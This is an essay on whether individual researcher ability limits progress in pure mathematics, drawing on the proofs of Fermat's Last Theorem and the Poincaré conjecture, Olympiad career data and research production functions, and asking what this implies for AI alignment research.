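# Researcher ability as the limit on progress in pure mathematics, and what it suggests for AI alignment research

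## Why mathematics is the test case for ability as a limit on progress

Pure mathematics is the study of abstract structures such as numbers, shapes and functions for their own sake. Its output is theorems, which are statements that have been proved. Most other sciences depend on laboratories, samples or patients, but a mathematician can do a great deal with time, a library and colleagues who will check the result. Mathematics is therefore the natural field in which to ask how far progress is limited by researchers' ability, rather than by their equipment or number. Individuals have finished problems that everyone else had failed to solve for generations (Andrew Wiles with Fermat's Last Theorem, Grigori Perelman with the Poincaré conjecture), and in 2026 AI systems began to settle well-known open problems as well. The question also matters to people working on AI safety who want to know whether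 abler researchers would speed up their field.

Drug discovery behaves differently from mathematics. Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* compares the number of new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the industry's research spending. Approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though DNA sequencing, drug screening and computational chemistry improved enormously. Extra researchers did not reverse the trend. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2017) estimates that research effort on new drugs rose ninefold from 1970 to 2014, while output per unit of effort fell about fivefold. There has been a modest recovery since 2010, and the FDA counted 46 novel drugs in 2025, against a yearly average of 38 since 2007. But Deloitte's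 *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the average cost of a late-stage drug at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $1.19 billion in 2010. Scannell attributes the problem to poor animal and laboratory models of disease rather than a lack of ideas. Many of these models predict poorly what will work in patients. In his account, the good models led to good drugs, which became cheap generics, and research moved on to diseases that have no good model, such as advanced Alzheimer's. Even a more able chemist has to wait for human trials to learn whether a drug for such a disease works.

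### Binding constraints

The two fields differ in what economists call the most binding constraint, meaning the one whose relaxation has the largest direct effect. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) recommended that governments with long lists of desirable reforms, but the political strength for only a few, start with this constraint. It need not be the most conspicuous one. For example, repealing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing may do almost nothing for a country's growth if firms there see little worth investing in.

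In research, the binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise a field's output most. A field can be short of several inputs at once, and the one its members complain about most is not necessarily the binding one. The constraint also changes over time, since a field that gets plenty of one input will sooner or later be limited by another. Hausmann and his co-authors largely set aside the effects of one reform on the next, reasoning that hardly anyone can predict them. Such effects are also hard to predict in research, where able people build better tools and train other able people.

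### What "ability" can mean

The claim that ability limits mathematics is ambiguous because people use "ability" for at least four things. In the strict sense, a researcher's ability is how hard a problem they can solve, given time and training. For a problem nobody has solved, *peak ability*, the level of the one or two strongest people alive, may matter most. A second meaning is the *number of able people*, which a country can raise by training more mathematicians of the kind it already has. A third is *hours of attention* spent on the problem, to which a brilliant number theorist adds nothing during a year of teaching and refereeing. The fourth is *serial time*, research time that extra people cannot shorten because each step needs the one before it.

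The remedies for these shortages differ widely, and we can learn little about the others from evidence about one. Tom Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) is about AI research, but its central criticism applies more widely. Economists estimate the effect of extra labour using data on more workers, with no data on smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times as fast. This is a guess by a few people about their own field, but it suggests that practitioners regard differences in quality as large.

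Two research teams that write the same paper produce only one paper between them, while two identical factories make twice as many cars as one. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, builds on this point, arguing that more researchers help only to the extent that somebody can divide the work into different useful pieces and combine the results. He remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, because they would have shared the same blind spots.

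Some work cannot be divided among people. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares illustrates this with a toy model of a research problem that takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that different people can do side by side. The other 100 form four strands, each of which takes 25 years of serial work. A workforce of 184 could finish in 25 years (180 people on the divisible part, one on each strand), and a workforce of 1,840 would also need 25 years. Soares gives Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry as examples of serial work. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* quotes these examples in discussing whether anything can be done about the problem. Soares's numbers are invented for illustration. His model also doesn't specify whether a strand takes 25 years for anyone, or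 25 years for a person of ordinary ability and ten for an exceptional one, a distinction that matters a good deal here.

### A production function for research

A standard formula from economics helps to state the difference between a field like drug discovery and a field like mathematics. Economists call it a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

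Here Y is the field's output, or pace of progress, K is the quantity of experiments, and L is the quantity of thinking. K and L are scaled to equal 1 at the starting point, so Y also starts at 1. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how much experiments matter. At the starting point, 1% more experiments raises output by *a*%, and 1% more thinking raises it by (1 − *a*)%.

The exponent r describes how well one input can substitute for the other. At r = 1 they are perfect substitutes and add up. As r falls, replacing one with the other gets harder, and when r is below zero, a fixed amount of either input limits output, however much of the other is added. For example, if K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, a negative r makes the term L^r shrink towards zero, so only the weight a remains in the bracket and output levels off at a^(1/r).

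Suppose r = −0.2 and a field gets thirty times as much thinking with no additional experiments. Then L^r is 30^(−0.2), or about 0.507. If a = 0.5, the bracket is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.507, or about 0.753, and raising that to the power 1/r = −5 gives an output of about 4. If a = 0.1, the bracket is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.507, or about 0.556, and output is about 19. These weights are illustrative, not measured from any real field.

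| Thinking, with experiments held at 1 | Output if a = 0.5 | Output if a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | about 4 | about 19 |
| 900 | about 10 | about 250 |
| unlimited | 32 | 100,000 |

When a = 0.5, experiments and thinking start out equally valuable, so any increase in thinking alone makes experiments the binding constraint. Once thinking has grown thirtyfold, 1% more experiments adds about twice as much to output as 1% more thinking. With a = 0.1, experiments become the binding constraint only after thinking has grown about 59,000-fold. Until then, extra experiments add little, and thirty times as many experiments with the same amount of thinking would raise output by less than a third. Pure mathematics is presumably close to a = 0, but not exactly there, because computers help mathematicians search for examples and test conjectures. At exactly a = 0, the formula reduces to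 Y = L and the ceiling disappears.

Davidson reports that estimates of r from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which at a = 0.5 means ceilings between about 2 and 100. For AI research he favours a value between −0.2 and 0, partly because the economic estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, a poor basis for predicting the effect of a thousandfold change. Direct measurement has not settled the matter. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted the formula to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They report the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. When K was raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, making the inputs easy substitutes. When K was the number of experiments near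 the size of the largest models, it was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that neither input can replace the other at all. Data on research computing were so sparse that they had to assume it was always one third of training computing, and they advise caution about both results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still allowed that computing for experiments might be a strong complement to research labour, and left the question for later work.

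Estimates from interviews are similar to those in the 0.5 column of the table. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies what would happen if thirty digital copies, each thinking thirty times as fast as a human, replaced each employee, giving the company 900 times as much thinking. The researchers guessed that progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster, and most named the running time of experiments as the main obstacle. The formula gives about 10 for a 900-fold increase at a = 0.5. The match is weak evidence because few people answered and they were unsure of their guesses.

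A commenter on Davidson's essay raised a further objection to using the formula this way. In the commenter's example, the world's only AI researcher is Bob, who has middling talent and thinks ten times more slowly than usual. Someone in that world could apply the same formula with a similar exponent and conclude that billions of superintelligences would speed up Bob's field only about fourfold. Actual AI companies already outpace Bob by far more than that. Davidson replied that labour would plainly be the bottleneck in Bob's world, so nobody could start the calculation from a balance between the inputs. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting point. A ceiling of 32 means 32 times the present pace, and it holds only if neither thinking nor experiments already dominate.

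For mathematics, the problem with the formula is that its labour term, L, treats thinking as one quantity. A thirtyfold increase in L could mean thirty times as many people, the same people with thirty times as many free hours, or people who can solve problems that nobody can solve now. Whitfill and Wu partly address this by raising the combined research input to a power of at most 1, which penalises parallel work, but they assume labour of uniform quality. Even if mathematics is limited by thinking and hardly at all by equipment, it does not follow that peak ability is the scarce part. Mathematicians also draw on the theory left by earlier generations and on one another's attention, and neither is among the formula's two inputs.

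### Proofs, and how people check them

A proof starts from axioms (the basic assumptions of a theory) or established theorems, and each further statement follows from earlier ones by rules of logic. If every step is correct, the conclusion holds in all cases and no later observation can overturn it. Mathematics therefore doesn't need trials, unlike medicine, where a drug that worked in a thousand patients may fail in the next thousand.

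Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. For example, Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that the 21-digit number 2^67 − 1 is not prime, but his method did not reveal any factors. Frank Nelson Cole published the factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, in 1903. Anyone can confirm his answer with one long multiplication on paper, but finding it meant searching through a vast number of candidates. Similarly, the author of a proof has to choose among many possible approaches, most of which fail, while the reader only has to follow the one that worked.

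Easy checking matters to the argument about ability because one person with the right idea can then convince an entire field, whatever their position in it, and a wrong idea wastes little more than the time spent on it. In drug discovery, it may take years of trials to tell an excellent idea from a mediocre one.

Published proofs can be hard to check, however, because authors leave out steps that they expect a specialist to fill in, and errors tend to occur in those gaps. Checking can take years if a proof runs to hundreds of pages and uses methods that only a few people understand.

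In a *machine-checked proof*, someone writes the argument in a formal language such as Lean, which leaves no gaps because every definition and inference must be explicit, and a program verifies each step. The checking requires no insight into the subject and is as reliable at the end of a long proof as at the start. It establishes that the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms as written. People still have to judge whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician had in mind, and a proof that passes may remain incomprehensible to human readers.

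### Why people ask what kind of field alignment is

*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Much of it is experimental: researchers train a model, observe what it does and change something. *Agent foundations* is the part of alignment research that seeks mathematical definitions and theorems about goal-directed systems in general. For example, its researchers ask which mathematical object should represent the informal idea of an "agent". They need little more equipment than mathematicians do.

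Soares places alignment work on a spectrum between these two types. Many people can share the work of observing how present-day systems behave. Work that needs the right concepts is more serial, and in the worst case it has to wait for a new generation that grew up with a half-finished version of the theory and is still young enough to rethink it. Commenters on his note drew opposite lessons. One thought alignment was so hard that smarter humans would be really important, and that highly enhanced adults could exist in 30 years. Another thought people reason badly from first principles without feedback from reality, so alignment will in the end have to proceed by experiment.

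This disagreement affects the practical choice of whether to pursue *human enhancement*, which means raising people's cognitive ability by biological or technical means, in this case to get better researchers. Enhancement would compete with direct safety work for money and talent, and it would take decades to produce researchers because enhanced children have to grow up first. That delay could be worth accepting if alignment resembles mathematics and lacks peak ability. If alignment is closer to drug discovery, the enhanced researchers would arrive late and still have to wait for experiments.

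## The case that individual ability limits mathematics

The argument for ability rules out other explanations. Mathematicians everywhere can read the same published theorems, and their equipment costs very little. Thousands of trained people have both, yet some problems go unsolved for decades until one person succeeds. People who hold this view conclude that the successful person had an ability the others lacked, and that a shortage of this ability limits progress in mathematics.

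In *Invisible geniuses*, a summary of their research for general readers, the economists Agarwal and Gaule (2018) start with Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture. The best mathematicians had failed to prove it for a century, and many expected it to remain unproved for another. Money and status do not seem to have motivated him, since he turned down the Fields Medal (the most prestigious award in mathematics), a million-dollar prize and posts at leading departments. His biographers attribute his success to an exceptional mind, trained from an early age in special Russian schools. He had achieved a perfect score at the 1982 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. Agarwal and Gaule ask how many others like him mathematics has lost.

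### Fermat's Last Theorem

Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that the equation a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in non-zero whole numbers when n is greater than 2. He added that he had a proof, but the margin was too small for it. Nobody else found one for more than 350 years, and by the 1970s the problem had gone out of fashion. Andrew Wiles had wanted to solve it since he was ten. He explained in NOVA's documentary *The Proof* (1997) that he put it aside as a research student at Cambridge because the only techniques available were 130 years old and did not seem to reach the root of the problem. His supervisor, John Coates, steered him towards elliptic curves instead.

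An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation in two unknowns, such as y² + y = x³ − x². For any prime q, one can count the solutions among the numbers 0 to q − 1, treating the two sides as equal if they differ by a multiple of q. This curve has four solutions for each of the primes 2, 3 and 5, so subtracting the count from the prime gives −2, −1 and 1. Multiplying out the infinite product t(1 − t)²(1 − t^11)²(1 − t^2)²(1 − t^22)²… gives a series in which the coefficients of t^2, t^3 and t^5 are also −2, −1 and 1, and the coefficient of t^q matches in the same way for every prime q. The product is a *modular form*, a highly symmetric function. Mathematicians call an elliptic curve modular if its counts match a modular form in this way.

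The modularity conjecture holds that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. It grew out of problems Yutaka Taniyama posed in 1955 and Goro Shimura's later work, and a 1967 paper by André Weil made it widely known. Computations supported it in many cases. But Wiles (1995) notes in *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* that mathematicians had until then proved it for only finitely many types of curve.

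Gerhard Frey connected the conjecture with Fermat's Last Theorem by asking what would follow if the theorem were false. Wiles dates the idea to 1985, while the Abel Prize citation (2016) dates it to 1984. Suppose that u^p + v^p + w^p = 0 for some non-zero whole numbers and an odd prime p, which is Fermat's equation with the signs rearranged. Frey used this hypothetical solution to write down the elliptic curve y² = x(x + u^p)(x − v^p). The right-hand side is zero at three values of x, and the distances between them are u^p, v^p and w^p, ignoring signs. A curve whose three distances were all pth powers would be so peculiar that Frey suspected it could not be modular.

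Frey had only a plausibility argument for this. Jean-Pierre Serre turned it into a precise conjecture, which implied that if Frey's curve were modular, there would have to be a certain modular form that a simple check rules out. Kenneth Ribet proved the part of the conjecture that was needed in the summer of 1986, after Barry Mazur pointed out over coffee that Ribet's existing argument already contained nearly all of the proof. After that, a proof of the modularity conjecture, even for only "semistable" curves, would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

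Wiles heard the news that summer and dropped his other research. He worked without a computer and told almost nobody what he was doing until January 1993. He planned to study each elliptic curve through its Galois representations, which record how the symmetries of algebraic numbers rearrange certain points on the curve. He wanted to show that these representations came from modular forms, first for the number 3, then for 9, 27 and so on. A theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell covered the case of 3. To go further, Wiles had to show that every representation that could extend that case came from a modular form. Mazur had been developing the theory that described the possible extensions.

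Wiles calls the spring of 1991 the turning point. An old paper by Ernst Kunz and John Tate's account of work by Alexander Grothendieck led him to a test for whether the two collections matched. To apply it in general, he still needed a bound related to a class number formula. That August, Coates told him about a new paper by Matthias Flach that seemed to be exactly what he needed, so Wiles set aside his own approach and spent over a year extending Flach's. In May 1993, he learned from a remark in one of Mazur's papers how to deal with some remaining curves by switching from 3 to 5. He announced the proof in Cambridge the following month.

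Wiles's proof had a gap. Nicholas Katz, a Princeton colleague in whom Wiles had confided, spent July and August checking the manuscript line by line and emailing him questions, sometimes twice a day. One of Wiles's answers did not satisfy Katz. Wiles first thought the gap would be easy to fix, but it was in his extension of Flach's method, on which the whole proof depended. Katz had heard the same argument in lectures that spring without noticing anything wrong.

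Richard Taylor, a former student of Wiles, joined him in January 1994. They failed to repair the argument, and an attempt to replace it by working with the number 2 failed in August. Taylor still thought Flach's method might be saved, so Wiles looked at it one last time to find out why it didn't work. On 19 September he realised that the approach he had abandoned in 1991 would work if he combined it with a result that Ehud de Shalit had explained to him at the Cambridge conference. In February, Henri Darmon had encouraged him to return to that approach. Wiles had ignored the suggestion, but in a lecture on the subject he had switched, almost without thinking, to the special primes that the final proof required. He and Taylor checked the details over a few days, and the completed proof appeared in 1995, with part of the argument in a joint paper.

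Ability helps explain why Wiles succeeded when other number theorists had the same opportunity after 1986. Coates knew the relevant methods well but did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Wiles told NOVA that many people had tried to prove the modularity conjecture before him but had never found a way to compare the number of elliptic curves with the number of modular forms. He made progress by counting Galois representations instead.

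Ribet's testimony is weaker evidence than it looks. He thought the conjecture was completely inaccessible and did not consider trying to prove it, so he is not an example of someone who tried and failed. He admired Wiles for having the audacity to attempt it. Wiles also gave the problem seven years of nearly undivided attention, which few of his colleagues could or would have done.

Much of the credit also belongs to Wiles's predecessors, and his own career is the best evidence of this. In the 1970s he already wanted to solve the problem and presumably had much the same talent, though less training, but he saw no promising way to begin. By 1986 Frey, Serre and Ribet had given him one. Some of what he needed was still unavailable. His student Ravi Ramakrishna finished a necessary piece of the theory of possible extensions only in 1991, and Wiles learned of de Shalit's result in 1993. Wiles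 said that nobody could have found this proof before the twentieth century.

### The Poincaré conjecture

The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere. Any loop drawn on it can shrink to a point without leaving the surface, but a loop on a doughnut can get stuck around the hole. A shape is called simply connected if every loop in it can shrink to a point. A three-dimensional sphere consists of the points at a fixed distance from a centre in four-dimensional space. In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether every closed, simply connected three-dimensional shape is a three-dimensional sphere, however distorted.

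Poincaré and several outstanding successors tried to prove his conjecture about the three-dimensional sphere, but every proof had a flaw, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute (2010). Stephen Smale proved the corresponding statement for spheres of five or more dimensions in 1961, and Michael Freedman later proved it for four. Their methods did not settle the three-dimensional case. William Thurston's more general geometrization conjecture proposed that every three-dimensional shape breaks down into pieces that each have one of eight geometries. Poincaré's conjecture is a special case of it. Thurston proved his conjecture for a wide class of shapes, but his methods did not apply to the three-dimensional sphere.

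In 1982 Richard Hamilton introduced a different method, in which a shape changes over time according to the *Ricci flow* equation:

∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g)

Here g is the metric, which determines distances within the shape, and Ric(g) is a measure of its curvature. The equation resembles the one for heat, and the flow tends to even out curvature as the spread of heat evens out temperature. A round three-dimensional sphere stays round and shrinks. If its radius starts at r₀, the equation reduces to r² = r₀² − 4t, so the sphere vanishes at time r₀²/4. Hamilton showed that any simply connected three-dimensional shape with positive curvature becomes rounder and rounder under the flow, so it must have been a distorted sphere from the start. He hoped to treat every other simply connected shape in the same way.

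The obstacle was that other shapes do not evolve so evenly. The three-dimensional counterpart of a dumbbell has two large round parts joined by a thin neck, which can pinch shut while the ends are still large. The curvature at the neck then becomes infinite, which mathematicians call a singularity, and the flow cannot continue. Hamilton's remedy, which *An Illustrated Introduction to the Ricci Flow* (2022) dates to 1993, was to cut out the region that is about to tear, replace it with better-behaved pieces and restart the flow. This is called surgery. But nobody knew what all the singularities in three dimensions looked like, so he could not say where to cut in every case. Progress on the conjecture stopped. When John Milnor described the state of the problem in 2000, it was unclear even whether the conjecture was true.

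Perelman posted his first paper, *The entropy formula for the Ricci flow and its geometric applications*, online on 11 November 2002 (Carlson, *Letter from the President*, Clay Mathematics Institute). It introduced a quantity he called entropy, which measures disorder in the geometry of the whole shape. Entropy can only increase over time, so the flow cannot return to an earlier state. Using entropy and a related local quantity, Perelman worked out what happens near a singularity. He found only a few kinds of singularity, each with a simple model, so he knew where to cut.

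Two more papers followed in 2003. *Ricci flow with surgery on three-manifolds* carried out the surgery programme. In it, Perelman proved that only finitely many surgeries are needed in any finite time. Otherwise, singularities might occur after one second, then another half second, then another quarter, and so on, and the flow would never get past two seconds. Starting from a simply connected shape, the flow with surgery produces only round spheres. Undoing the cuts joins spheres to spheres, which gives another sphere, so the original shape was also a sphere. Perelman also proved Thurston's larger conjecture.

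Perelman's papers were brief, and others had to fill in a great deal of detail. The Science News article *Million-dollar math prize awarded, but not necessarily accepted* reports that dozens of mathematicians spent several years completing and verifying the argument. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott's *Notes on Perelman's papers* runs to 269 pages in its published form. John Morgan and Gang Tian wrote a book, *Ricci Flow and the Poincare Conjecture*, and Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published a third detailed account. These teams made the proof something mathematicians could rely on, but Perelman supplied the ideas that got the field unstuck.

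This is better evidence than the Fermat case that ability limits progress. Hamilton's equation had been in print for twenty years, and Hamilton, who knew it better than anyone, could not get past the singularities. Lack of interest or of access to the literature cannot explain his failure. However, Perelman also had an unusual combination of knowledge. His proof drew on a theory of how geometric shapes behave in the limit, to which he had made important contributions and which had seemed unrelated to Poincaré's problem. An equally able mathematician who knew only one of the two subjects might well have failed.

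Perelman himself did not see the proof as his work alone. He declined the million-dollar prize, and the Associated Press (2010), citing the Russian agency Interfax, reported that he considered his contribution no greater than Hamilton's. Hamilton had supplied the Ricci flow equation, the surgery technique and an important inequality that the proof uses. The equation, at least, did not depend on Hamilton alone, because the physicist Daniel Friedan arrived at it independently while working on quantum field theory. But Friedan was not trying to classify shapes, and it was Hamilton who saw how the equation could be used in geometry.

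### Olympiad scores and later careers

People choose these two stories because one person finished a famous problem, so they are not evidence of how often ability makes the difference. To learn that, it helps to follow everyone in a group of talented people, including those who never became mathematicians. Agarwal and Gaule (2020) did this in the published version of *Invisible Geniuses* for the 4,710 people who took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000, using the final appearance of anyone who competed more than once.

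Each country sends up to six contestants, who must be under 20 and not yet at university. They attempt six problems worth seven points each. The average score in the sample was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. Agarwal and Gaule matched the contestants to records of mathematics doctorates, to papers and citations up to 2015, and to lists of Fields medallists and speakers at the International Congress of Mathematicians, where an invitation to speak is an honour. About 22% had earned a doctorate in mathematics, 1% had spoken at the congress and 0.2% had won a Fields Medal.

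The researchers then estimated how each outcome varied with the score, comparing contestants from the same country and allowing for differences between Olympiad years. Their longer discussion paper, also called *Invisible Geniuses* (2018), repeats the analysis for the 1,023 contestants who went on to a mathematics doctorate.

| Change per extra Olympiad point | All contestants | Those with a mathematics doctorate |
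|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mathematics doctorate | +1 percentage point | n/a |
| Papers | +2.6% | +2% |
| Citations | +4.3% | +4% |
| Chance of speaking at the congress | +0.1 points | +0.2 points |
| Chance of a Fields Medal | +0.03 points | +0.07 points |

These are large differences within an already highly selected group. A contestant who scored one standard deviation (11 points) higher than another was about 11 percentage points more likely to earn a mathematics doctorate, when the average chance was 22%. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones. High scorers were more likely to enter the profession, and the right-hand column shows that they also achieved more once they were in it, even compared with contestants from the same Olympiad who took their doctorates at the same university.

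Among people with mathematics doctorates, an Olympiad gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a graduate of one of the world's top ten departments. Only 145 gold medallists had doctorates, and only about nine of all the contestants (0.2%) won a Fields Medal, so the true ratio could be much higher or lower, although chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Agarwal and Gaule tested whether an Olympiad medal itself helps a career, by creating opportunities or raising confidence. They compared contestants who narrowly earned a medal, or a better one, with those who narrowly missed it. In 2000, for example, 30 points earned gold and 29 earned silver. They found no sign that the award helped, though the estimates were imprecise. Higher scores also predicted more success among people with the same medal. So the advantage seems to come from something the score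 measures, rather than from the medal.

That something need not be ability in the strict sense. Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" for problem-solving capacity in the teenage years, whether innate or the result of practice, and take no position on which matters more. Comparing people from the same country removes some differences in coaching, but not those between two contestants from the same team. Motivation is even harder to separate from ability. A teenager who loves mathematics will probably practise more, score higher and later choose a career in research, and this could happen without any unusual gift. If motivation were the main explanation, making people more intelligent would do less for mathematics than the table suggests.

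An Olympiad also tests only part of what research requires. Contestants know that each problem has a solution, and they have to find it quickly, without books or colleagues. Researchers must also decide which questions to ask. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depended on Taniyama, who by Shimura's account made many mistakes but "in a good direction", and on Frey, whose essential contribution was an observation he could not prove. An Olympiad score might not reflect either talent. Scores alone explain only about 8% of the variation in contestants' doctorates, papers and citations. This probably understates the importance of ability, because six problems are a noisy test and everyone in the sample was already very good, but most of the difference between contestants' careers still comes from other factors.

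### Equal scores, unequal careers

Agarwal and Gaule also compared contestants from richer and poorer countries who had the same score and competed in the same year. Those from low-income countries produced 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations than those from high-income countries. Contestants from middle-income countries also did worse, but by less.

The two percentages are regression coefficients on logarithms, −0.337 and −0.560, read directly as percentages. This works well for small effects but exaggerates large reductions. Converting the coefficients exactly (e^(−0.337) is about 0.71 and e^(−0.560) about 0.57) gives deficits of roughly 29% and 43%, which are still substantial. These figures are also approximate, because the researchers added 1 to every count before taking logarithms, to keep people with no papers in the data.

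Most of the gap between contestants from low-income and high-income countries seems to arise before a research career begins. Contestants from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than those from high-income countries, 26% of whom earned one. Among contestants with a doctorate, Agarwal and Gaule found smaller differences, most of which were not statistically significant. The shortfall was in doctorates earned in contestants' home countries, and no increase in doctorates abroad made up for it. Contestants from countries with weak mathematics departments earned fewer doctorates at home, which suggests that a lack of places to train is part of the explanation.

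Other possible explanations are that students in poorer countries enter the Olympiad to get into a good university rather than to become mathematicians, and that better-paid work attracts them more. Heavier coaching could also have raised their scores above their underlying ability. The evidence is against this, since they were less likely to have competed more than once and so had probably had less coaching, but repeat appearances are only a rough measure of training.

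These findings count against the argument by elimination that opens the case for ability. If talented people needed only published theorems and a desk, those with equal scores should have produced similar output wherever they grew up. They did not, so other inputs must also be scarce, such as training, a salaried post or a reason to stay in the subject. The findings also support the claim that the world wastes mathematical talent. High-income countries had about 15% of the world's population but 64% of the Olympiad gold medallists. Many people who could have become excellent mathematicians presumably never had the chance to compete.

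### What "irreplaceable" means

Agarwal and Gaule's 2018 discussion paper describes exceptional teenagers as having an "irreplaceable ability to create new ideas" over their lifetimes. They are asking whether other mathematicians would make up the output lost when a talented person leaves the subject, not whether anyone else could ever prove the same theorems. Others might make up the loss if effort, luck or training could substitute for talent, or if there were enough talented people that losing a few made no difference.

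The researchers think neither is likely, for two reasons. First, Olympiad medallists far outperform other mathematicians, even graduates of the same departments, and the gap is widest for the rarest achievements. Of the 26 Fields Medals awarded between 1994 and 2018, 14 went to former Olympiad medallists, 12 of whom had won gold. Second, such people appear to be scarce. The abstract of the 2020 version claims more mildly that people who excelled as teenagers are "especially capable" of advancing knowledge, but its conclusion still holds that other mathematicians could not easily replace the lost work.

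Neither reason quite establishes the point. Gold medallists achieve more on average than graduates of top departments, but this does not show whether a medallist is replaceable. That depends on what would happen to the medallist's problems if the medallist went into banking. Somebody else might solve them a year later, or they might stay unsolved for fifty years. We cannot tell which from the careers of those who stayed in mathematics.

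### From able individuals to a limit on the whole field

The same difficulty affects the larger claim that ability limits the pace of mathematics. Suppose ten problems in a field become solvable each year because somebody has just completed the theory they need. A hundred mathematicians compete to solve them, and the ten ablest usually solve eight. Ability would predict papers, citations and prizes very well in this field, but it would have almost no effect on the pace. If the ten ablest people left, the other ninety would solve the same problems a few months later, and if ten more like them arrived, they would be competing for the same ten problems.

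Suppose instead that eight of the ten problems are too hard for anyone but the ten ablest. If those ten left, the field would solve two problems a year. More people like them might solve hard problems left over from earlier years. A study of careers would find the ablest tenth solving four-fifths of the problems in both cases, although ability limits progress only in the second.

Some outcomes in the Olympiad study are especially uninformative on this question because the number of honours is limited. The International Mathematical Union awards at most four Fields Medals every four years, however much good mathematics there is. Doubling the number of people with Olympiad gold-medal talent would roughly halve each person's chance of winning a Fields Medal without changing the number awarded. Invitations to speak at the congress are also limited. The number of papers has no such limit, but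 Olympiad scores are much more weakly linked to papers than to top honours, and paper counts are a poor measure of progress on hard problems.

Agarwal and Gaule roughly estimate that if contestants from low- and middle-income countries had produced work at the same rate as equally talented contestants from high-income countries, the whole sample's output would have been about 10% higher in papers and 17% higher in citations. The calculation multiplies each income group's deficit by its share of the contestants and sums the results, so it assumes that every additional paper is a net gain. They acknowledge that this may be wrong if the number of important problems is fixed or if newcomers take research posts from others, as seems to have happened in the United States after Soviet mathematicians arrived.

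The two famous proofs suggest that at least a few of the hardest problems would probably have taken much longer to solve without one particular person. Wiles said that for the first several years he had no fear of competition, because he thought nobody had any real idea how to prove the modularity conjecture. Nobody else had a proof when his broke down in 1993, and nobody finished one in the year he took to repair it, although everyone in the field knew his general strategy by then. Perelman's announcement surprised the experts. Kleiner remarked that the solution could have come a hundred years later, or never. This was a guess, but he was one of the people best placed to make it.

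This conclusion is narrower than that of the argument by elimination. It concerns peak ability applied to problems for which the necessary theory was nearly complete, and most mathematics is not like that. The Olympiad study also does not show what people more able than any living mathematician could do, since its sample included none. A better test of the general claim would be to measure how a field's total output changed after a sudden change in the number of able mathematicians working in it.

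## The case that inherited theory, shared attention and time limit mathematics

Many mathematicians doubt that exceptional individuals determine how fast their subject advances. They think a problem becomes solvable once earlier work has supplied the necessary theory and enough people understand it. Progress then depends on the existing theory, on how much attention mathematicians can give one another's ideas, and on years of steady effort. Terence Tao advocates this view, even though he was a child prodigy and one of the youngest Fields Medalists.

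### Tao on genius

*Does One Have to be a Genius to Do Maths?* (Tao, 2007) answers its title question with an emphatic no. Tao wrote the essay for his graduate students, and the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* reprinted it in January 2024. He argues that mathematicians need hard work, a thorough knowledge of their field, some knowledge of others, conversation with colleagues, patience and "a reasonable amount of intelligence", but not a "genius gene" that produces deep insights from nothing. He describes great results as the cumulative achievement of many good and great mathematicians over decades or centuries. He includes Wiles's and Perelman's proofs, since both men built on theory that others had left unfinished. Such cumulative progress also takes serial time.

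Tao accepts that some mathematicians are faster, more knowledgeable or more creative than others. But there are far more interesting problems than the best people could cover, so others can still contribute. Economists call this comparative advantage. Suppose one mathematician could solve four problems a year in geometry or three in combinatorics, while a weaker colleague could solve one in geometry or two in combinatorics. The first is better at both subjects, but could solve at most four problems a year alone. If the first works on geometry and the second on combinatorics, they can solve six.

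This is a good argument that the number of mathematicians matters. It is less informative about peak ability, because it depends on the weaker colleague being able to solve some of the problems worth solving. If only one person could solve a particular problem, the colleague's help elsewhere would not get it solved.

Tao had also remarked that exceptional intelligence has almost no bearing on who becomes an exceptional mathematician. The blogger afiodorov challenged this and published Tao's answer, which distinguishes prediction from causation, in *Terry Tao replies to my comment on his blog* (2015). Tao expects exceptional intelligence to be a very poor predictor of exceptional productivity among students entering an elite doctoral programme. The correlation might even be negative because of a selection effect called Berkson's paradox. Such programmes select for achievement, which some students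 reach mainly through brilliance and others mainly through persistence, so the most brilliant of those admitted may be less persistent than the rest, even if the two traits are unrelated in the wider population.

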